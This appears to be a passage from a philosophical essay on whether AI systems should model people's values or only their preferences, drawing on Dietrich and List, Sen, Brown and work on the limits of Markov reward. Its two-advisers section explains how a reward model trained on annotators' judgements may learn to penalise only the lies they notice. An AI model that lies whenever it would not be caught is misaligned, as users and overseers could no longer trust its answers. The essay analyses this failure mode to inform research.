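When only sweetness is salient, the cake that is only healthy has no salient properties, so it counts as the empty set and the person prefers the cake that is only sweet. When both properties are salient, she prefers the healthy cake. In this theory, her preference changes because her focus does, while her weighing relation stays the same. An observer who saw both choices might instead conclude that she was inconsistent or had changed her mind about cake.

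The weighing relation has at least two interpretations. It may describe a person's disposition to prefer options with some properties to options with others, or it may represent the person's judgements about which combinations of properties are better. The second interpretation is closer to a moral value, although what a program could estimate from behaviour is closer to the first.

The same framework can represent moral motives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player might receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and the other player 0. If every player ranks outcomes by the sum of the payoffs salient to her, a player who considers only her own payoff prefers to defect whatever the other does. A player who considers both payoffs prefers to cooperate, because cooperating gives a total of 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of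 2 if the other defects. The two players weigh payoffs in the same way and differ only in whose payoffs they consider.

### The axioms and the theorem

Dietrich and List derive the weighing relation from two conditions on how preferences respond to salient properties:

- **Axiom 1.** If two options have the same salient properties, the person is indifferent between them.
- **Axiom 2.** If more properties become salient, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, the person's preference between those two options stays the same.

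*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) defends the second axiom against an apparent counterexample. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He then starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, which puts him in a more sophisticated mood. His preference reverses, even though neither restaurant serves wine. Dietrich and List answer that another property, sophisticated food, must also have become salient, and one of the restaurants has it. That may be right, but the same answer would protect the axiom from any counterexample unless we can tell independently which properties are salient.

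The theory needs extra assumptions to be fully testable, but modest ones are enough to give it some testable content. For example, if people can focus on at most three properties at a time, no preference ordering can have more than eight levels, because three properties, each present or absent, form only eight combinations.

The theorem also assumes that if two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing only the properties they share. Given this condition, a person's orderings satisfy both axioms if and only if they are property-based. Without it, someone could satisfy both axioms and still rank {P} above the empty set in one state and below it in another, so no single weighing relation would fit. Whether real people satisfy the axioms is an empirical question, but anyone who accepts these conditions is committed to one stable ranking of property combinations that underlies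 all of a person's changing preferences. That ranking is unique except for combinations that never compete with each other.

The weighing relation can be intransitive even when the preferences it produces are transitive. In the 2013 paper, a buyer chooses among three cars, each with a different two of the properties "fast", "big" and "green". Her preferences are transitive in every motivational state, yet her weighing relation ranks "fast" above "big", "big" above "green" and "green" above "fast". This circle doesn't show up in her preferences because no state makes her compare all three properties individually. If the market also offered cars with just one of the properties, or none, and her preferences still satisfied the axioms, the circle could not occur. A modeller who works from a narrow set of options can therefore recover a value system that would produce circular preferences over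 a wider set.

In a simpler special case, each property has a fixed weight and the person adds the weights up. If universal health care has a weight of 2 and cheap health care for oneself has a weight of 1, the person prefers universal care that is expensive for her to cheap care that is not available to everyone. In the general theory, a property's importance can also depend on which other properties are present. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that moral reasons work this way. On his view, an act's illegality is sometimes a reason against it and sometimes, when the law is unjust, a reason to do it in protest.

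### Two advisers

The theory makes it easy to construct people with different values but the same familiar preferences. Suppose two financial advisers both like to please their clients. One cares about honesty more than about pleasing them, and the other cares more about not getting caught in a lie. Each ranks options the way the cake eater does, with honesty or not getting caught replacing health, and pleasing the client replacing sweetness.

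| What the adviser can say | What the honest adviser sees | Rank | What the cautious adviser sees | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A welcome truth | Honest, pleasing | Top | Safe, pleasing | Top |
| An unwelcome truth | Honest | Middle | Safe | Middle |
| A pleasing lie the client will detect | Pleasing | Bottom | Pleasing | Bottom |
| A pleasing lie nobody can detect | Pleasing | Bottom | Safe, pleasing | Top |

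The advisers rank the first three options identically. If a client asks about a failing fund and there is no good news to give, both will give the bad news rather than tell a lie the client will detect. If the client can't detect the lie, the honest adviser still gives the bad news, but the cautious one lies.

As with the two writers in the first section, comparing familiar options cannot show which of the two values an adviser holds, because the honest options are also the safe ones. Asking the advisers about undetectable lies may not help much either. The cautious adviser has a reason to say he would tell the truth, since admitting he would lie would expose him.

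Annotators who compare an AI system's replies can create the same problem, because they mark down only the lies they notice. A reward model that penalises only noticeable lies will fit their comparisons at least as well as one that penalises all lies, and better if they missed some.

In the terms of Dietrich and List's 2013 paper, the cautious adviser's preferences over the familiar options are justifiable but not justified. Acceptable reasons, weighed in an acceptable way, would lead to the same preferences, but those are not the reasons he has. A client who checked only those rankings would see no difference between the two advisers.

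### Predicting choices among new options

In their 2016 paper, Dietrich and List work out when a model of someone's reasons can predict choices that a ranking alone cannot. Their most cautious method makes a prediction only if the available options match those in some past choice on every property in the model, including those the person ignores. A bolder method compares only the properties that seem to matter to the person, but it also requires the circumstances to resemble those of the past choice. The boldest requires the circumstances to match only in features that affect what the person focuses on.

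Suppose an observer has watched an adviser choose among a welcome truth, an unwelcome truth and a detectable lie, and must now predict the choice between an unwelcome truth and an undetectable lie. The cautious method gives no prediction, because no past option was both dishonest and safe. The bolder method gives two, because both honesty and fear of getting caught explain every past choice. If the observer assumes honesty, the new choice resembles the earlier one between an unwelcome truth and a detectable lie, so the observer predicts the truth. If the observer assumes fear of getting caught, it resembles the earlier one between a welcome and an unwelcome truth, so the observer predicts the lie.

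Dietrich and List prove that the bolder method is accurate if the explanation that fits the past choices also holds for the new ones, but we cannot tell from past choices alone whether it does. This qualifies the argument's conclusion, because modelling values improves predictions only if the model has the right values.

The cautious method may still be useful in an AI system. It gives no prediction when the system meets a combination of properties it has not seen before, and the system could then ask a person what to do instead of guessing. So an agent might act acceptably in a new situation without knowing which value generates the preferences. It would still need a list of the properties that might matter, or it would not recognise an undetectable lie as new.

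### Agreement on every verdict

Moral theories can agree about every option, unlike the advisers, who agree only about familiar ones. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) adapt their framework to moral theories. They represent a theory by the properties that matter in each situation and a weighing relation over those properties. Together, these determine the theory's verdicts about which options are permissible, which they call its deontic content.

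The verdicts do not determine the two parts. Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content. One of their examples is ethical egoism, the view that people ought to pursue their own interests. In one version, Ann's welfare matters for Ann and Bob's welfare matters for Bob, so different properties matter for different people. In another, the same property, "my own welfare", matters for everyone. The two versions always give the same verdicts about what anyone should do, but the first is relativist about what matters and the second is universalist. Dietrich and List prove that every relativist theory their framework can represent has a universalist counterpart with the same verdicts, although the counterpart may have to count properties that depend on the situation.

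In the best-known claim of this kind, Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kant's ethics and Thomas Scanlon's contractualism make essentially the same recommendations from different starting points. Dietrich and List accept that such agreement is possible in principle but do not endorse Parfit's example.

Dietrich and List report that the philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks it matters little which of two moral theories we choose if they give the same verdict in every case. They compare his view to instrumentalism in science, which holds that a theory's main purpose is to fit the observations, so the choice between two theories that fit equally well matters little. Scientific realists reply that at most one of the theories correctly describes the causes. Dietrich and List argue that, similarly, anyone who thinks moral reasons are important should want a theory to identify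 the right ones. They quote Douglas Portmore's remark that "moral theories are in the business of specifying what makes acts right".

Dreier's view is hard to fault as far as a machine's behaviour goes. If two theories agree about every possible situation, no new option can make them disagree, so the third premise is false of that pair. A machine that followed one perfectly would act just like a machine that followed the other. But developers only ever have a sample of verdicts, and theories that agree on a sample can disagree elsewhere, as the advisers do. Reasons also help when a verdict turns out to be mistaken, because a developer who knows the reasons for it can find other verdicts based on them.

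### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of how people get from values to actions in three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options by several evaluative concepts, such as honesty or kindness, and each concept has its own procedure for scoring or ranking them.
2. **Commensurate.** The person combines these judgements, as far as possible, into a preference ordering suited to the context. Some pairs of options may remain unranked.
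3. **Decide.** The person chooses an action in light of the resulting ordering, which may be incomplete.

The short story from the first section shows why it helps to separate the stages. Suppose a reader scores possible replies to the writer out of ten for honesty and kindness. Blunt criticism gets 9 and 2, tactful criticism gets 8 and 7, and praise gets 2 and 9. If honesty always comes first, the reader will prefer blunt criticism. If the reader wants the kindest reply that scores at least 5 for honesty, they will prefer tactful criticism. Only the way of combining the scores has changed. If two readers chose differently, a record of their choices would not show whether they disagreed about what honesty is or about how much it matters.

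Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this model as a description of human decisions, not as a design for AI systems. They don't assume that people go through all three stages for every decision. Someone may tell the truth out of habit, and the model explains that habit by the values that make sense of it.

A simpler proposal would treat values such as honesty and kindness as the inputs, or features, of a single utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in its favour but have two main objections. A utility function assumes that people can always trade their values off against one another, and it doesn't record why they make the trade-offs they do. They also think that calling values "features" makes them sound simpler than they are. Many values are thick evaluative concepts, which both describe and evaluate, and applying them can take a good deal of reasoning. For example, judging whether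 an action was helpful requires working out what someone else was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it, and judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with existing work in the field.

The objection about complexity applies to a short list of directly observable features, but not to features in general. A neural network that estimates other people's goals could produce a helpfulness score, which a utility function could use like any other input. The objection about trade-offs is harder to answer, because adding features doesn't help if people sometimes have no common scale for combining them.

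### Utility functions over richer features

Defenders of preferences can go further and say that a utility function over rich enough features already is a model of values. Dietrich and List's own work gives them some support. The 2010 paper shows that the weighing relation can be redescribed as a stable preference over options as the person perceives them, and treats which description is better as a question for psychology. By 2016 they were calling the same relation a "fundamental preference relation". On this reading, the honest adviser simply prefers options perceived as honest, and the dispute between values and preferences is partly about words.

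Dietrich and List discuss the suggestion that modellers should define each option as a bundle of the properties that matter. They answer that modellers don't know those properties in advance, and that the properties can vary with the situation. For example, a dinner guest who politely avoids the largest slice of cake may take a medium slice when there is a bigger one on the plate, but refuse the same slice when it is the largest. Anyone who defends the model this way concedes most of what the critics wanted, since someone still has to find out which features the person responds to.

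Adding every conceivable feature doesn't solve the problem. The 2017 paper shows that if the list includes properties as specific as "being this option in this situation", the framework can represent any set of verdicts. Such a representation only restates the verdicts and implies nothing about new cases, because those properties never recur. The features have to be few and general enough to recur, and they have to be the right ones. A reward model with a feature for "noticeable lie" but none for lies in general will fail in the same situation as the client who trusts the cautious adviser.

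With ten properties and fixed weights, a modeller has ten numbers to estimate. If the importance of each property can depend on all the others, as Dancy thinks, the modeller has to rank 1,024 combinations. No dataset of ordinary choices is likely to cover them evenly, so any workable model has to assume that most properties don't interact.

### Properties that are not reasons

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz is sympathetic to the model but calls it a "rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory" with some added flexibility. Multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of applied decision analysis, already treats options as combinations of properties. Dietrich and List's model also lets the relevant properties change from one situation to the next.

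His main criticism is of Dietrich and List's claim that the salient properties are the person's reasons. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which cup colour is the only salient property predicts her preference correctly, although colour is not a reason for it. Dietrich and List could define a salient property as one that is a reason for the person, but then their theory would presuppose the notion of a reason instead of explaining it.

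Schwarz also argues that the model leaves out many reasons. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but someone who carries one values staying dry, not the rain itself. The rain is a reason because it means the umbrella would help her stay dry. Schwarz therefore distinguishes what ultimately matters to a person from facts about how an action would promote it, and thinks Dietrich and List model only what ultimately matters.

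Neither criticism undermines the argument for modelling values. The coffee case supports the second premise, since a love of coffee and a love of red cups lead to the same choice until someone swaps the cups. The umbrella case shows that a machine needs a model of what leads to what as well as a model of what the woman values, because it would misunderstand her if it recorded "rain" as one of her values. The same may apply to the cautious adviser. He may care about getting caught only because he could lose his job, in which case he might lie openly to a client at a firm that rewards lying.

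### Choices underdetermine values too

If preferences over familiar options are compatible with several sets of values, as the critics argue, then a machine cannot infer the values from those preferences, which is awkward for their argument. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants, and their result applies to values at least as much as to utilities.

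Even a complete record of someone's choices may not show why they made them. In the attraction effect, for example, shoppers become more likely to choose a product when the shop adds a clearly inferior version of it. Dietrich and List show that two models explain this effect equally well and predict the same choices. In one, shoppers always care about how many of the available products a given product beats. In the other, each product on display draws attention to a different comparison, so what shoppers care about changes with the display.

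Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's evaluative concepts, and they suggest using language as well. Language models learn from text how people use words like "honest", including in situations that few of them have faced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would build this knowledge into a structured model of human decisions, such as the three-stage model, instead of relying on the language model alone. A system could then learn from text that a lie is still a lie when nobody finds out, which it could not learn from the advisers' choices in familiar situations, though it would need other evidence to identify which of the two advisers it was dealing with.

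For that, the system needs evidence about the individual. It could look for choices that distinguish between the competing explanations, as swapping the cups would, or ask people for their reasons. Dietrich and List warn that when people defend their choices against criticism, they often cite reasons that would have justified the choice but didn't motivate it. A system that learned values from these stated reasons would wrongly conclude that honesty motivated the cautious adviser.

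## Whether a ranking of options can express every moral view

Even if a machine had learned exactly what a person considers right in every situation, a designer who wanted to store those verdicts as preferences would still have to turn them into a ranking of options. Some ordinary moral rules don't fit any ranking of the options as people usually describe them. Whether a ranking can express these rules depends largely on how freely the designer may redescribe the options.

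### Rightness functions

A rightness function specifies which options in each set of available options are morally permissible. Dietrich and List write K for a situation in which someone has to choose, [K] for the options available there, and R(K) for the permissible ones. R(K) can include all the options or only one. If it is empty, the person faces a moral dilemma and will act wrongly whatever she does.

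A ranking represents a rightness function if, in every situation, the permissible options are exactly those that rank at least as high as everything available:

R(K) = {x in [K] : x ≽ y for every y in [K]}

The same ranking has to work in every situation. Suppose an assistant's possible replies to a weak short story are ranked, from best to worst, as tactful criticism, blunt criticism and praise. Blunt criticism is wrong when tactful criticism is available, but right when the only alternative is praise. A new option can make an old one wrong only by ranking above it.

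### Sen's slices of cake

A well-known counterexample, due to the economist Amartya Sen, is the polite dinner guest of the previous section, who may take any slice of cake except the biggest. From a plate with a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the plate holds only the medium and the small slice, the medium one is now the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one. No ranking of the slices gives both verdicts:

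1. On the full plate the medium slice is permissible, so it must rank at least as high as every slice there, including the small one and itself.
2. On the smaller plate the medium slice is not permissible, so there must be some slice there that it does not rank at least as high as.
3. By step 1, that slice can't be the medium slice itself, so it must be the small one.
4. The medium slice therefore both does and does not rank at least as high as the small one, which is impossible.

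The argument doesn't depend on the ranking being transitive or complete, so dropping those conditions doesn't help. A utility function fails too, because it would have to assign the medium slice a number both lower than the small slice's and at least as high.

Dietrich and List adapt a theorem by Marcel Richter that shows exactly which rightness functions no ranking can represent. Suppose option A is on a menu, and for each option on that menu there is some situation in which A is permissible and that option is available. If a ranking represents the verdicts, A must be permissible on this menu too. The medium slice fails this test because it is permissible on the full plate, where the small slice is also available, but impermissible on the smaller plate.

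For the same reason, a single ranking cannot express some more serious moral rules. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) considers a rule that permits any outcome with at least 80% of the well-being of the best available outcome. If the available outcomes contain 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the threshold is 96 and the outcome with 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the same outcome is right. The outcome with 100 is available and right in both cases, so a ranking would have to place 80 below 100 in the first case and level with it in the second.

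### Redescribing the options

The standard reply is that the guest is choosing between acts, such as "taking the largest slice on offer" and "taking a slice that is not the largest", rather than between slices. Under this description, taking the medium slice from the full plate is a different option from taking it from the smaller one, where it is the largest. A ranking that places taking any smaller slice above taking the largest gives the right verdict in both cases. It also applies to plates nobody has considered. For example, if there are five slices of different sizes, the guest may take any of the four smaller ones.

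However, a modeller can express any rule as a ranking this way. Dietrich and List show how to do it mechanically, by replacing each option with a pair consisting of the option and the situation, such as "the medium slice from this particular plate". Each new option occurs in only one situation, so the modeller can rank the permissible ones above the impermissible ones without contradiction. The method works just as well for a rule that requires guests to take the biggest slice on even dates and the smallest on odd ones. But, like the overly specific properties in the previous section, these options never recur, so the ranking gives no guidance at the next dinner party.

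The philosopher John Broome raised the same worry about transitivity. His character Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly, so his preferences form a circle. The circle disappears if "staying at home after turning down Rome" and "staying at home after turning down the mountains" count as different options. Maurice then ranks the first of these highest and the second lowest, with the two trips in between. If modellers may always split options like this, requiring transitivity rules out no one's preferences.

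### Where redescription should stop

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might pass this test, but the date of a dinner party presumably would not. But applying the test requires a view about which differences can rationally matter, and Maurice's preferences don't supply one. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that standard decision theory assumes the description of the outcomes already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it can't determine whether that description is legitimate. This is a fair account of what decision theory does, but it leaves the modeller to find the right description by other means.

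Dietrich and List also argue that asking whether a ranking can represent a set of verdicts is useful only once someone has provisionally decided which properties could matter morally, perhaps because those properties are natural, simple or salient to people. In one of their examples, a person can cure one young patient of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one patient, and the billions over the 10,000, but the one patient over the billions. These choices seem to form a cycle, which Dietrich and List remove by adding a single property, disrespect. Helping the billions has this property only when someone could have been saved from a far greater loss instead. Disrespect has a moral rationale and could apply to other cases, unlike the property of being "the option of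 helping the billions in this situation".

Two other philosophers, Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore, have defended "consequentialising", which means finding a ranking of outcomes that reproduces the verdicts of a theory not originally about outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* distinguishes their aims. Dreier thinks that every plausible moral theory has such a counterpart and that the two differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Because he accepts that the distinction between the two sorts of theory is empty, he doesn't need to limit redescription. Portmore wants the ranking to explain the verdicts, so he requires it to match what the agent ought to prefer. What someone ought to prefer can differ from what anyone ought to do. For example, if a rescuer can save only one of two groups, perhaps a mother ought to prefer that he save the group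 that includes her child, even if he ought to save the other, slightly larger group. When a verdict would require a ranking that nobody ought to have, Portmore's method may require giving up the verdict.

Brown limits the form of the ranking instead. In his definition, a theory is consequentialist if its verdicts follow from exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, which is the same for everyone. He proves that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

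- **Agent neutrality.** Two people with the same options have the same permissible options.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always permissible.
- **Dominance.** If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right where x is available.

Politeness and the 80% rule both violate dominance. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can violate the ban on dilemmas, if someone cannot avoid breaking at least one prohibition. Some defenders of consequentialising would allow a circular ranking in such cases, so that every option ranks below another. Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible.

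Brown's result depends on the assumption that any finite set of worlds could be a menu for any agent. He acknowledges that if some worlds are open only to one person, agent neutrality may have nothing to rule out. Dominance may also have nothing to rule out if each world's description includes the menu, because no world then appears on two menus. So the proof doesn't settle how much a description may include.

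There is therefore a reasonable limit on redescribing options, but it comes from a view about what matters, not from the ranking. Someone building a model can test a new description by checking whether it recurs and leads to sensible verdicts in new cases. "The largest slice on offer" passes this test, so politeness is a good objection to ranking slices but not to ranking in general. The objection still matters for design. If a company tells its travel assistant never to book the most expensive hotel on a list, a reward model that scores each hotel by itself can't represent the rule, however many comparisons it learns from, but one that also takes the list as input can.

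### Duties that differ from person to person

Many people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to prevent several other killings. Counting killings as very bad outcomes doesn't capture this view, since ten killings would still be worse than one. In Dietrich and List's version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine of them if Jim, a passer-by, kills one. On a strict view, Jim must refuse. If the captain had to choose between the same two outcomes, this view would forbid him to kill the ten. A single ranking of the outcomes would favour the same outcome for both men.

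The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking. Jim's ranking puts killings by Jim at the bottom, and the captain's does the same for killings by the captain. Separate rankings still aren't enough if Jim has already set a trap that will kill two people and can disarm it only by killing a third. Under a ranking that counts all of Jim's killings equally, he should kill the third person now. To forbid this, the ranking must also depend on the time and give special weight to what Jim does at the moment of choice.

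| What the ranking counts | Kill one to stop the captain killing ten? | Kill one now to stop his own trap killing two? |
|---|---|---|
| All killings | Yes | Yes |
| Killings by Jim | No | Yes |
| Killings by Jim at the time of choice | No | No |

With both indices in place, the tools of decision theory can be applied to duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this is why the philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his own theory, which is not about outcomes. A bare prohibition on killing doesn't settle what to do when an action might kill someone, but a theory with numerical values can be used to weigh the risk.

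Absolute prohibitions are hard to express as numerical penalties. If killing has a finite penalty, saving enough lives will outweigh it. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the alternative for an absolute ban on lying, in which each agent treats their own lies as infinitely bad. But an infinite penalty multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. An ambulance driver who treated killing this way could never accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian to reach a dying patient.

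The indices also mean giving up the idea of one good that everyone should promote. Brown considers combining everyone's rankings into a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and a person. Such a ranking would have to compare Jim's position in one world with the captain's in another, but neither man could face a choice that depends on that comparison. Many different rankings therefore fit the same verdicts, and Brown concludes that these theories give each agent a different thing to maximise. With an index for time, even one person has no single ranking to follow through life. Today, Jim ranks killing tomorrow above killing today, but tomorrow he will rank the same two options in the opposite order.

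Another objection is that consequentialising a theory gives the wrong explanation of its verdicts. On the consequentialised theory, Jim must not kill because he ought to prefer a world in which he hasn't killed, which can sound like concern for his own innocence at other people's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry answers that the victim's value as a person can explain why Jim ought to have that preference. This is plausible, but a machine that learned only the ranking would not learn the value that explains it.

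Permissions cause a different difficulty. Someone with a severe headache may take her last aspirin or give it to a stranger with a mild one, though keeping it would relieve more pain. Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism allows both by ranking acts twice, once by everyone's total welfare and once by the total for everyone except the agent. An act is permissible if it is top or tied for top in either ranking. Brown shows that this violates dominance too. Suppose the options give the agent and one other person welfare of (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0), with the agent's listed first. When all three are available, (0, 1) is permissible and (1, 0) is wrong, but if (1, 1) is removed, both are permissible.

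### Preference and commitment

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for others affects what people do. If a person acts to stop torture because hearing about it makes her feel ill, her motive is sympathy. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel any worse off, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something about it, her motive is commitment. Acting on sympathy can improve a person's own welfare, while someone acting on commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves her worse off than another available option.

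Whether such a duty is itself a preference depends on which of the three meanings from the first section is used. If a preference is a choice, the answer is trivially yes, since she chose to do her duty. If it is a liking, the answer is no. If it is a judgement that takes everything into account, as Hausman recommends, the answer is yes, because the duty is one of the things she took into account. Sen complained that economists used one ordering for all three purposes, and so could not describe a person who acts against her own interests. He suggested ranking the orderings themselves, so that a person could hold that it would be morally better to act on a different ordering than on the one she has.

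If preferences are read as overall judgements, a ranking can include commitments, but satisfying a preference may not make the person better off. Consider a woman who visits a difficult uncle every Sunday out of duty. An assistant that learned from her choices might conclude that she enjoys the visits and suggest more of them. One that learned from her mood afterwards might offer her excuses to cancel. Both assistants would have accurate data but no record that she goes because she thinks she should.

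### What a reward function can express

Reinforcement learning usually works with a narrower format than a ranking of whole outcomes. A Markov reward function gives a number to each step, based only on the current state and action, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that such a function cannot easily express a desire to keep a promise, because the state would have to contain all the relevant history. For example, suppose an assistant may or may not promise a colleague a summary in the morning. In the afternoon, it either writes the summary or does other work. The other work is more useful unless the assistant made the promise, so the reward for writing the summary should be higher than the reward for other work if it made the promise, and lower if it didn't. But if the afternoon state records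 only the time and the list of tasks, the state is the same in both cases, and so are the rewards.

As in the cake problem, a fact is missing, but here it is about the past rather than the menu. Adding "promise outstanding" to the state solves this but increases the number of states. With ten possible promises, each outstanding or not, every original state becomes 1,024 states.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied these limits in general. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of courses of events. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, so a set of acceptable policies resembles a rightness function for whole patterns of behaviour. They proved that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can capture. One such task is to "always move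 the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

Another of their examples works like taking turns. Suppose an assistant serves two customers, Ann and Bob, on Monday and Tuesday, and fairness requires that each goes first once. Ann–Bob and Bob–Ann are acceptable, while Ann–Ann and Bob–Bob are not. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total reward, V, together they earn 2V. The two unfair policies contain the same four daily rewards in different pairs, so together they also earn 2V. Neither can earn more than V, so each must earn exactly V. The reward therefore cannot favour the fair policies, because fairness here depends on how the two acts relate, and the total only adds up a separate score for each act.

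Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that determines whether a suitable reward exists and finds one if it does. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

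*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines the computer scientist Richard Sutton's hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, called reward. The paper starts with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between them. If these preferences satisfy the four standard conditions of expected utility theory, some reward function represents them, but that function may depend on the entire history.

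Two of the standard conditions exclude some moral views. Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of options, which people with incommensurable values may not have. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is a murder, an absolutist will judge every gamble with any chance of C to be worse than B, so no standard utility function can represent an absolute prohibition.

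For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must satisfy a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It is equivalent to this equation, where t is a first step, h is everything after it, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Because γ(t) is never negative, the first step can shrink the difference in value between two continuations or leave it unchanged, but it cannot reverse which is better. Promising to write the summary does reverse this, because it makes writing the summary better than other work, which would have been better without the promise. Someone who values keeping promises therefore violates the condition, unless later observations include the promise.

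A later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), gives necessary and sufficient conditions for expressing three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. A duty to keep one's decisions reversible would be a modal task.

These results apply unevenly to chat assistants. A reward model for a language model usually scores a reply together with the conversation that precedes it, so the state already includes promises made earlier in that conversation, but not those made in previous conversations unless the developer stores them. Fairness across users is harder to capture. If the reward model scores each conversation separately, its scores can't reflect whether the assistant gave two people with the same problem very different help.

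### Logic and memory

A utility function over whole histories avoids the Markov limit, but it brings back the problem of unlimited redescription. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more than oranges, or her utility function may assign a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. The second explanation fits her behaviour perfectly but does not help predict what she will buy next.

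They recommend formats that can refer to the past but have more structure. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A designer can use it to write "always, if the assistant makes a promise, it eventually keeps it" as a formula that a program can check against a record of events. The wording needs care because, without a deadline, an assistant that puts off a promise for years has not yet broken this rule.

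A reward machine is a small set of memory states that runs alongside the agent and determines which rewards apply. For promises, two states might be enough. Making a promise moves the machine from "nothing owed" to "promise owed", and keeping the promise moves it back. If the deadline passes while the machine is in "promise owed", the agent is penalised. In effect, the machine adds only the missing fact to the state, so the state grows much less than if it recorded the whole history. The designer still has to decide which facts to track and write a program that recognises when the assistant makes a promise.

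Formulas also fall short when duties conflict. If an assistant has promised two colleagues the same hour, a formula requiring it to keep every promise will be false whatever it does. The formula doesn't determine which promise to break, so the designer has to add weights or priorities.

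## Values that cannot be ranked against each other

A designer who gives conflicting duties weights or priorities assumes that the duties can be compared. But sometimes, even after long thought, a person can't say which of two options is better and doesn't think they are equally good. A standard preference ordering can't represent this judgment.

### Completeness and gaps

Completeness requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a preferential gap, in which a person neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equal. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom.

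Indifference and a gap can look the same in a single choice, since someone in either position might hesitate or toss a coin. The difference appears when one option improves slightly. A shopper who is indifferent between two identical tins of soup will take whichever is a penny cheaper. An extra penny, or even a month's rent, is unlikely to settle the matter for someone who can't decide whether to emigrate. A utility function can't represent this difference because it gives each option a number, and either two numbers are equal or one is larger.

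Philosophers use the term "incommensurability" for gaps in rankings, but they define it differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some use it when two things have no common unit of measurement, and others only when neither thing is better and they are not equally good. Two things can sometimes be ranked without a common unit. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that no unit measures how much an apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, yet the achievement clearly contributes more.

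### The small-improvement argument

The main argument for gaps uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A woman can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better for her. Now suppose the law firm raises its offer by £1,000 a year.

1. Neither the law career nor the music career is better than the other.
2. The better-paid law career is better than the original one.
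3. The better-paid law career is still not better than the music career.
4. If the original law career and the music career were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid law career would beat the music career. By step 3 it doesn't, so they are not equally good.
5. The original law career is therefore neither better than the music career, nor worse, nor equally good.

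All the comparisons have to concern the same thing, such as how good the career would be for her overall. If step 2 were about money and step 3 about fulfilment, the argument would equivocate.

A parallel argument applies to preferences. If she prefers the better-paid law career to the original, but doesn't prefer either to music, or music to either, she can't be indifferent between law and music. This version is also a problem for a utility function, and it makes no claim about which career is really better. Chang cites a 2016 study by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make such judgements, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two more recent studies as evidence that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete.

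### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

When a woman cannot rank two careers, some philosophers think that one is better or the two are equal, and that she could tell which if she knew more about both lives. Chang replies that people sometimes have all the information they need. Someone choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches is the authority on which hurts more, and may reasonably judge that neither does, even after one becomes slightly milder. This reply works best for tastes and pains. Few people have the same authority over whether freedom matters more than security, so ignorance remains a plausible explanation of many moral cases.

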